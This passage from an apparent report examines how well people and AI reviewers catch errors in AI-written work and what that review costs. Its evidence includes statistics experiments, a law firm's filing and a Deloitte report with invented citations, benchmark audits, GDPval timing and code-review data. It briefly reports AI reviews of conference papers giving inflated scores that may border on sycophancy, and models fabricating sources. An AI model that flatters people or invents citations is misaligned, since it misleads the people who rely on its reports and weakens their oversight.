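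The models often spotted the problem when they saw only the analyst's claim and instructions to review the statistics. All six identified the impossible interval in at least 95 per cent of reviews. They did much worse on the marketing example, where the analyst reported a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect) of 0.00003. The study compared 14 regions, which can be split into two equal groups in only 3,432 ways, so its method couldn't give a p-value below about 0.0003. No model identified this more than 23 per cent of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they saw, so even under these conditions their objections were a poor guide to whether something was wrong.

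Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources and 1 means it matched the analyst. The table shows the results when nobody in the chat agreed with the analyst. The checklist specified which statistical checks the models should make.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
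|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics persuaded the models almost as much as valid ones did. The models seemed to be swayed by methods that sounded right for the question rather than by technical language in general, since an analyst who used jargon from the wrong field had little influence.

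Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism, because models that gave less weight to the impossible statistics also gave less weight to the valid ones. Their figures are a little more encouraging, since the checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. For GPT-5.4, it cut the influence of the impossible ones by almost half and hardly affected the valid ones. They call the checklist unrealistic because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance. However, a domain expert could list the flaws common in a field and have an AI reviewer check for them.

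The experiment covers only real sources that shouldn't be trusted. The models didn't have to check whether a source existed or supported the claim. Developers have also released newer versions of several of these models.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI system that reviews its own work has to recognise when its explanation doesn't support its answer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, presented as if it were correct. In a separate request, they asked each model whether its answer was right and its explanation wrong. The models answered yes 79 per cent of the time, ranging from 47 per cent for GPT-5 to 100 per cent for GPT-4o, a much older model.

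When an explanation was meant to be incomplete rather than wrong, the models flagged it only 46 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. People in Park's experiment also found missing steps the hardest errors to notice, which suggests that unstated assumptions may be hard to catch too.

However, the test can't show whether a model failed to write the explanation as instructed or failed to judge it afterwards, because Mancoridis and Hitzig had nobody check the explanations independently. If a model was supposed to leave out a key step but wrote a complete explanation, its later "no" would be correct but counted as inconsistent. A model that tends to say "yes" would score well, since "yes" counted as the consistent reply in both tests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many flawed explanations an AI reviewer would catch in someone else's work.

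Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' scores on 12 such consistency tests with how often they repeated physician-confirmed medical mistakes. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. The comparison is observational and covers few models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic didn't predict mistakes on it. But a model that applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it reviews will approve its own error, so its approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct.

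### AI critics for human reviewers

AI can also help human reviewers instead of replacing them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Later projects, including DeepSeek's work with a meta-verifier, tried to reduce false reports within the AI system.

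The largest trial of AI help for reviewers took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference. Their system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the paper and the review and sent private comments to the reviewer, who could ignore them. It sent comments on 18,946 reviews. Most of the other selected reviews got none because they were already good enough, and some because the comments failed automatic quality tests.

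The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6 per cent revised their review, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Thakkar and colleagues selected 100 revised reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, and two AI researchers compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time, but because of how the reviews were selected, this figure doesn't describe the typical review. Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were 6 per cent longer. The comments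 had no clear effect on whether papers were accepted.

This is good evidence that AI comments can make reviews clearer, but the trial didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. The system wasn't designed to raise new criticisms, and it rarely pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings, because the researchers required certainty and a quote of the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. A trial of error detection would need papers with known or planted errors.

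James Zou, one of the trial's researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI reviewers are best at finding inconsistencies anyone can verify, such as a number in the text that doesn't match the table. He considers them weaker at judging whether research is new or important. If he is right, an AI reviewer should catch the bad sum in the van brief but might miss the charging assumption.

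Many reviewers were already using AI in their own way. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025), as summarised in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), found that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews for the 2024 conference were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 per cent. The scores may be higher because reviewers who use AI are more lenient anyway or have less time, but Zou also says that AI's subjective judgements can border on sycophancy, which would also raise scores. In the randomised trial, where the AI system commented on people's reviews but never proposed a score, average scores didn't clearly change.

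## Records from practice: court filings, benchmarks, clinical trials and journals

Researchers usually know where the errors are in an experiment, but in practice an organisation learns about an error it missed only if someone later finds it, and that person may be an outsider. An opposing law firm found errors in a New York court filing in 2026, and an academic and a journalist found errors in an Australian government report in 2025. Both documents came from firms that had trained their staff to check AI output against its sources.

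### A court filing with an invented case

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, filed an emergency motion in a US bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. The firm asked for temporary orders to protect the company's assets. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed earlier cases and cited a case that didn't exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

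Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April. The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI, in which they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires an independent check of every citation. The lawyers who prepared the motion hadn't followed these rules. The firm's general citation review also missed both the AI errors and others that people seem to have made. The letter doesn't explain whether the citation reviewers opened each case or only checked the format of the references.

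The firm attached a list of corrections with 21 entries for the motion. Many change only a page number or a date, but some affect the argument. The motion quoted one court as saying that a party's conduct had "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction substitutes a different quotation. Another entry appears to delete a claim that the Bankruptcy Code expressly allows the kind of order the motion requested, one made without notice to the other side. A partner who judged only whether the motion was persuasive would probably have missed these errors, because finding them requires opening the case or the statute.

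After the complaint, the firm reviewed all its other filings in the matter and found 21 more places to correct in five documents. It believes people made these errors, which include wrong paragraph numbers and wrong titles for reports by the United Nations human rights office and Amnesty International. The firm didn't say which of the motion's own errors came from AI, so the corrections can't show whether AI made the work worse than usual. But the second look at the sources found errors that the normal process had missed, even in documents where nobody suspected AI.

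Boies Schiller had a good reason to check the citations, because a false one weakens its opponent's case. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* reports that the firm represents a group of debtors who object to the proceedings. Few documents outside a courtroom have a reader with such a strong reason to check them. The council's van brief would have one only if, say, a diesel supplier stood to lose the contract.

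### Repeated checks of one government report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the rules and software it uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte delivered a short statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report on 4 July. The department has since released much of its correspondence with the firm, which gives an unusually full record of who checked what.

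| Date in 2025 | Who checked | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 July | Deloitte's project team | Citations and a case summary that AI had edited | Some errors, which they corrected |
| 1 July | The department | Links and page numbers | Broken links and misplaced or missing page numbers |
| 22 August | An academic, through a journalist | Four academic sources | Three that didn't seem to exist and one with the wrong title |
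| 22 August | Deloitte | The same four sources | Errors, supposedly only in the footnotes and reference list |
| 27 August | The journalist | A court order quoted in the report | An invented quotation and the wrong case number |
| After 22 August | The department | The citations, one by one | More sources that it couldn't find, and wrong details |
| By 26 September | Deloitte, under its chief risk officer | The statement and the report | Further wrong citations and errors in the case summary |

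The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at every footnote in its check on 1 July but didn't ask whether the sources were real. Emails it released list 12 "formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Most of the links had a stray space in the address, but three led to a missing page, which can be a sign of an invented source, as the audit of news assistants found.

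Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, later alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Someone who knows a field can notice when a footnote cites a book that a colleague never wrote. A reviewer without that knowledge could still have found the problem, but would have had to search for every title cited.

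### How the false sources got in

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance released. After finishing the analysis, the project team used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the draft citations and format them in a standard style, using the team's source list. The team described both tasks as "publishing related". But a language model asked to complete a citation may supply details that nobody gave it. The team might have checked more carefully if it had thought of this as research instead of formatting.

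Deloitte's two accounts of its review don't quite agree. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training, which stresses checking against source materials, and had missed some errors. In a letter of apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If staff followed the process and still missed the errors, the process needs to change, but if they skipped it, a better process might not have helped.

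### Replacing a source without rechecking the claim

Deloitte answered the journalist's first questions within hours. It told the department that the errors in no way affected the substance of the report, and supplied replacement references. Six footnotes had cited particular pages of one of Crawford's supposed books. Deloitte replaced all six with the same real book chapter and gave no page numbers. It replaced an article on social security that didn't seem to exist with two sources, one of them an article by the same author about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office.

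These replacement sources exist, but a reviewer would have to read the chapter to know whether it supports six different statements. Deloitte kept the same claims and looked for new sources to support them, whereas sound researchers start with sources and base their claims on them.

Five days later the journalist reported an invented quotation in the main text of Deloitte's report. The report attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name. Deloitte had wrongly said that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list, probably because it had looked mainly at the sources the journalist had named.

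The department then checked the citations itself. In the shorter of the two documents, which had 44 footnotes, it marked 13 entries for review. It couldn't find four of the sources, and most of the other problems were wrong names or dates. The department also missed errors. In the longer document, one footnote places a work on Dutch social assistance in an edited book, and another places it in a journal. The department marked both "accurate", with a link to a page for the work. Its notes mostly address whether a source exists and is cited with the right details, and seldom whether it supports the report's claim.

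The academic did raise that question about one source. The report used an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney to support a modular design for the software. The academic objected that Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that a modular system would make it easier to treat people individually. An assistant with a search engine can confirm that Carney's article exists, but judging this dispute takes someone who understands both welfare law and the design of the system.

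### What changed and what it cost Deloitte

Deloitte's final review corrected the citations and the case summary, and added an account of the AI tool it had used, with the department's permission, to analyse the software code. The firm stood by all its findings and recommendations. That is plausible, since the bad citations came from a formatting step after the analysis. But if a conclusion doesn't change when a source is removed, the source probably gave it little support. Deloitte's own risk officer also directed the review, so the firm was vouching for its own work.

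The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the revised report in October 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 with a version that made further corrections (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025). The notice doesn't list the further corrections.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22 per cent of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. These figures don't include the time that officials spent checking the report. By December 2025 the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

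### Which failures become public

Both cases involve invented sources, which may reflect how errors come to light as much as how common they are. An invented source is embarrassing to explain and easy to prove, since the supposed author can confirm that she never wrote the book and a journalist can report it. An unstated assumption, like the one about charging in the van brief, is much harder for an outsider to expose, and the organisation can defend it as a matter of judgement. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of failures that involve false citations and understates the share that involve assumptions and reasoning.

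CNA reports that US judges have penalised lawyers in dozens of cases for filing AI work they hadn't fully checked. These cases show that certain errors can get through a professional firm's process, but they can't provide an error rate. That would require knowing how many filings used AI, how many of those contained errors, and how many errors nobody noticed. There is also no matching set of filings that went through a deeper review, so the cases can't show how much a better process would reduce the errors.

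### Benchmarks that marked right answers wrong

Benchmarks are easier to audit because developers keep the questions and reference answers, so others can recheck the whole set. They also depend on expert review, since an error in a reference answer affects the score of every model tested.

The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) give an estimated average of three to five minutes to review a question. The paid raters in the DeepMind experiment took about as long to check a single sentence, and many of the exam's questions are at graduate level. Reviewers had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, and could ask the question's writer for a fuller rationale. They then scored the question on a five-point scale that mostly describes its difficulty. Reviewers who weren't convinced by the answer could choose "unsure".

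Under these instructions, reviewers saw the reasoning but had little time to work through it, so for many questions the process was probably closer to answer review than to full review. Yeadon and colleagues found that some of the physics questions that passed had more than one defensible answer, though they didn't test whether more review time would have prevented this.

Any filter that keeps questions because AI models fail them raises the share of questions with false reference answers, which makes the reviewers' task harder. Under the instructions for Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers must confirm that the model got the question wrong. But a model's answer can differ from the reference answer because the reference answer is false. As an invented example, suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a false reference answer, and a model correctly answers 90 per cent of the other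 950. If the developers keep only the questions where the model's answer differs from the reference answer, they keep 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 flawed ones. The share of flawed questions rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent before any reviewer sees them.

Even careful authors can leave many errors in hard questions. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. These errors can include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers, so the share of reference answers that were wrong may be lower.

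The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI models problems from real software projects and grades their code by running tests instead of comparing it with reference answers. OpenAI's February 2026 audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or about one in six in the whole benchmark, even if the tests for all the others are sound.

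Here the answer check produced false alarms, whereas in most of the cases so far it let errors through. The audit was well suited to finding false alarms because OpenAI looked at problems that models failed. Tests that accept faulty code are more likely to be among the problems that models pass, which the audit didn't cover. An organisation that rechecks only rejected work will likewise miss errors in the work it accepted.

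### Research results that the original authors rejected

Open-ended research may have no reference answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

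A reviewer who checked only whether the agents had completed the engineering would have judged the work more favourably than the authors did. The authors were unusually well qualified to judge because they had already worked on the same questions, but they may have preferred their own approach to an equally sound alternative. Two papers are also a very small sample. A stronger test would have experts who hadn't worked on the questions review the same results, with some seeing only the finished paper and others also seeing the code and data.

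### Checking every entry in a clinical trial

Clinical trials offer an older comparison between checking everything and checking selectively. Doctors and nurses enter patients' results into the trial's database and can make mistakes when copying figures from the medical record. In source data verification, a monitor visits the hospital and compares the entries with the record. In risk-based monitoring, the organisers focus on the data that matter most for safety and the trial's conclusions. They also check the data centrally for unusual patterns and visit hospitals that seem to have problems.

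Brosteanu and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of monitoring clinical trials in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned hospitals within several trials to extensive on-site visits or to monitoring matched to the trial's risks, then sent auditors to look for serious problems. Risk-adapted monitoring did no worse, within a margin the researchers had set in advance, and extensive monitoring took far more of the monitors' time on site.

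This is better evidence than a list of failures because it includes a comparison group and an independent audit. But expert monitors checked sources in both groups, so it compares two amounts of source checking and provides little evidence about reviewing only the finished result. The risk-based approach also requires knowing in advance which data matter. A trial's protocol specifies the main outcome before the first patient joins, but for the van brief, someone would first have to work out that the saving depends on where drivers charge their vans.

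Even thorough source data verification can show only that the database matches the medical record, not that the record is right. If a nurse misreads a blood pressure gauge and writes down the wrong number, the trial monitor will find that the entry and the record agree. A central check might reveal that one hospital's readings all end in zero, a pattern that is easy to miss when comparing entries one at a time.

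### Planted errors in peer review

Peer review, in which journals ask experts to judge a paper's methods and reasoning before publication, is one of the longest-running forms of deep review. Godlee and colleagues (1998) tested it at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, by adding weaknesses in design, analysis and interpretation to a paper and sending it to the journal's reviewers (*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*). On average, the reviewers commented on fewer than half of the weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no clear difference.

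Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave *BMJ* reviewers three papers with planted errors and trained some of the reviewers between papers. Reviewers missed most of the major errors, and training had only a small effect. Reviewers who recommended rejection tended to find more errors than the others.

The counts may be low partly because reviewers stop once they have enough reason to reject a paper. For example, a reviewer who finds that a trial's randomisation was biased may not list the remaining faults. This would be a problem for a client who plans to correct an AI-written report and use it, because the unlisted errors would stay in the report.

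Peer reviewers also usually work from the manuscript, without the patient records or the full data, so they can question the method and reasoning but often have to trust the figures. Trial monitors can check those figures, but reviewing the method isn't part of their job. Full review, as this report defines it, includes both tasks, and neither set of studies measures them together.

### Citations that people got wrong

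In quotation-accuracy audits, researchers check whether the works cited in a published article support its statements. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined the results of many such audits. A substantial minority of statements didn't match the cited source, and some of the mismatches were serious. The articles predate AI chatbots, and experts had reviewed many of them before publication.

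These audits give a rough idea of what source errors look like without AI. An author might overstate a finding, cite an article for something it only mentions in passing, or copy a reference from another paper without reading the cited work. An unsupported citation alone therefore doesn't show that an AI-written draft is worse than a person's. Citing works that Crawford never wrote is a different kind of error, because a human author who misdescribes a source has usually started from a real one. A reviewer used to people's mistakes may try to check whether page 47 of a familiar-looking book supports the claim without first checking that the book exists.

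## What expert review costs an organisation

Deloitte repaid almost A$100,000 over errors that its own reviewers could have caught. Catching them would have meant paying experts, delivering later, and taking the experts away from other work. An organisation that counts only the drafting time AI saves will overestimate its savings, and OpenAI's figures give an idea of how much.

### Reviewing every draft

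For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. Experts then compared AI systems' work with a professional's. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, doing the task takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and assessing the AI version took an expert 109 minutes. At median US wages, doing the task costs $361 and reviewing the AI version costs $86.

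GPT-5 finished a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the professional. But someone has to decide whether the draft is good enough and do the task by hand if it isn't. The expected time is then

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the share of drafts that pass. Patwardhan and colleagues set w at 39 per cent, the model's win rate against the professional. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

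The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one passes. If every draft has the same chance w of passing, the expert needs 1/w drafts on average. These take (M + R)/w minutes, or 291 minutes for GPT-5, which is a speed-up of 1.39. Under either approach, AI saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is 28 per cent here. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of comparisons, so an expert who kept asking it for new drafts would take more than twice as long as one who worked without it.

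Some of the assumptions make AI look worse than it is. Experts can often repair a rejected draft without starting again. Lijo calculates that GPT-5's speed-up with one draft could be from 1.12, if every rejected draft needs a complete redo, to 3.56, if repairs take no time. The formula also leaves out any review of the professional's own work, though a supervisor would often check it.

Other assumptions make AI look better, because the formula treats review as perfect and leaves out the cost of very serious mistakes. Other experts who rated GPT-5's losing entries judged about 3 per cent of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

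The 109 minutes is also only a rough guide to how long a full review would take. The graders had the request, the reference files and the finished products, but no record of how the AI system had worked, so a full review could take longer. But the graders also had to read at least two versions of the work, whereas a reviewer normally reads one.

### Newer models

Newer models do much better on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model beat or tied with professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports rates of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates include ties, while the 39 per cent for GPT-5 counts only wins. Counting ties seems to make little difference, though, because The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports 38.8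 per cent for GPT-5 with ties included.

OpenAI also says that GPT-5.2 produced its outputs more than 11 times as fast as experts. This figure covers only drafting and implies up to 37 minutes per draft. The last two rows of the table are this report's own estimates, based on 37 minutes per draft for both newer models and an unchanged 2025 review time.

| Model | Drafts that pass | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one passes |
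|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 per cent | 0.87 times as fast | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 per cent | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 per cent | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 per cent | 2.0 | 2.4 |

If GPT-5.5 took only 4.5 minutes per draft, its speed-ups would be 2.3 and 3.0. Even a model whose drafts always passed couldn't reach a speed-up of 4, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one.

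With GPT-5 and one draft per task, redoing failed work takes an estimated 246 of the 360 minutes. With GPT-5.5, review takes an estimated 109 of 207 minutes, more than half the total. As drafts improve, an organisation can save more time by cutting review and will less often see a reason to keep it.

### Delay, lost output and disputes

Delay grows faster than the workload. A simple standard queueing model assumes one reviewer, work that arrives at random and review times that vary widely. In this model, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 109 minutes and the reviewer is busy 45 per cent of the time, the average wait is about an hour and a half. If the workload doubles, the reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait rises to more than 16 working hours.

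Experts who review also produce less of their own work. At GDPval's average times, four reviews take slightly longer than completing one task. The loss is greatest when most of what they review is worthless. O'Reilly says maintainers of open-source software, including Daniel Stenberg of the curl project, are "drowning" in plausible bug reports, some written with AI. A few of these reports describe real security flaws, but to find them, maintainers have to do most of the work of investigating every report, time they could spend on better ones.

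Reviewers also disagree. In GDPval, two experts gave the same verdict on a comparison 71 per cent of the time. If an organisation had two experts review each report and called in a third when they disagreed, review would take an average of 250 minutes per report at GDPval's rates, or 62 per cent of the time needed to write the report by hand. This estimate is probably too high, because experts are likely to disagree less about whether a report is good enough to use than about which of two reports is better.

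### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how review changes when AI raises output comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

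Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate of its effect, which allows for changes across the whole company, is a 1.46-fold increase.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier total. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

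| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39 per cent | About 21 per cent |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| An automated AI review | About 19 per cent | About 84 per cent |

These shares understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. On that scale, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment.

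Pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-authored changes weren't followed by bug fixes more often than by new features. Perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had found little, or the AI reviewers replaced them well. But these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools, so others may not see the same gains.

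Open-source projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or use it heavily. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of prolific contributors probably caused it. The rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

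*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Changes from contributors who didn't own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If this is common, reviewers are giving less time to the changes where unfamiliarity with the code makes mistakes most likely.

### Who does the extra work

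*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people who work on software projects. Of these, 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. For 57.7 per cent, the increase was moderate or large. These figures are self-reported, but they fit the company's records.

The same thing seems to be happening with written reports. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026), first published by The Conversation, describes what managers said at an industry panel in New Zealand. According to them, people who are good at prompting AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they don't know. A domain expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. The report's author used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer 20 per cent, and now it is the other way round.

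Those percentages don't show that each report takes longer to review. Suppose a report used to take ten hours, eight from the author and two from the reviewer. If the author now spends half an hour and that is 20 per cent of the total, the reviewer still spends two hours. The reviewer's extra work would then come from the number of reports. The author can write 16 in the time that one used to take, and checking them all would take the reviewer 32 hours.

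Tate and Yang report that overloaded experts sometimes "let it go", and that burnout and turnover are high in the organisations they spoke with. When experts leave, less experienced colleagues may replace them and approve AI work more readily. The article is based on a discussion rather than measured hours, but less experienced people also missed more errors in the experiments with radiologists and programmers.

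An opinion article in Social Europe cites a poll of more than 2,000 US workers in which 57 per cent of managers said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied on AI. The article doesn't name the poll, so the figure is a reason to look for better data rather than evidence of how common such rework is.

### Fatigue, loss of skill and liability

An hour of review late in the day may be worth less than an hour in the morning. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests for permission. The researchers recommend training supervisors to recognise the signs and rotating them out of the role. Rotation adds to the cost of review because the organisation needs more qualified reviewers than it would need just to cover the hours.

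Billing can make the problem worse. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that lawyers who bill in six-minute units can hardly verify every piece of AI work. At GDPval's average review time, one review would fill 18 of those units, and a client may object to paying for them when the AI system produced the draft in only a few minutes.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it the irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice people get for when they must take over. Social Europe gives the example of airline pilots, whose skills had declined so much with automation that in 2013 US regulators called for more manual flying. It also describes an experiment with school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that gave them answers did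 worse in a later exam than those who practised without it, while a tutor that gave only hints did no harm.

Neither example measures how well experts review AI reports after years of doing nothing else. But experts can review partly because they have done the work themselves, and an organisation that gives all its drafting to AI has no obvious way to train their successors. It could have people do some tasks by hand. On the estimates above, a task takes 404 minutes by hand and 207 with GPT-5.5 and review, so doing one task in ten by hand would add about 20 minutes to the average. That seems a modest increase, though nobody has shown that one in ten is enough.

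Someone also has to answer for the result. An AI system can't bear legal responsibility, and Tate and Yang note that this responsibility usually falls on the organisation using the system. In some professions the person who signs is also responsible. Judges have penalised lawyers for false citations, for example. The reviewer may have had little chance of finding the error, and eDiscovery Today calls a reviewer in this position a "scapegoat in the loop". She might have seen a tidy paragraph and an "Approve" button, but not the sources the system ignored or the assumptions it made.

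Liability rarely appears in a budget because it is uncertain, but it can cost more than the reviewer's pay. For example, a hypothetical report with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 loss has an expected cost of $1,000, more than ten times the average cost of a review in GDPval.

### What expert judgements cost developers

Developers who test or train AI systems on expert judgements have to pay for many reviews of the same work. For GDPval, OpenAI took three outputs from each model for each of the 220 tasks and had three experts judge each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so judging one model separately would take one person more than a working year and cost at least $93,000 at the wage implied by the $86 review. Experts sometimes ranked several models' outputs together, which would reduce the total.

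The real hourly cost was probably higher. Patwardhan and colleagues say they paid the experts well, but don't give the rate. They also say median wages probably understate what such experienced people charge. Other projects have also needed a lot of expert time. The medical reasoning study, for example, needed 62 hours of expert marking.

Costs like these are probably one reason the published expert comparisons cover only the 220 public tasks, a sixth of the full set. Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense of expert graders as a limitation and offer an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. It agrees with human experts 66 per cent of the time, not far below the 71 per cent agreement between two experts. But it can't grade every public task, and the researchers don't consider it a full replacement for experts.

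### Ways to reduce the bill

The simplest way to spend less is to review only a random sample. If the sample is large and has no errors, the organisation has some evidence that it can leave the rest unchecked. In Lijo's experiment, the AI system that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs. If those count as independent audits, the true error rate is below 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A full check would have been worth its cost only if the rate were above 4.5 per cent.

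Review was a waste of money in that case, because neither set of briefs had errors. Having one AI model write the briefs and another check them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the second model write them by itself. But Lijo knew there were no errors only because software could compare every figure with company accounts. For most reports, finding out whether a sample is free of errors takes a full review of every report in it. Sampling also doesn't help the people who receive the unsampled reports. If reviewers check one report in ten, they never see nine in ten of the errors.

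A second option is to review high-stakes work fully and check the rest more lightly. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, setting targets for how deeply people review the others, and tracking the code that people no longer see. Some developers use AI for part of this sorting. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 per cent used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13 per cent used it to choose between pull requests.

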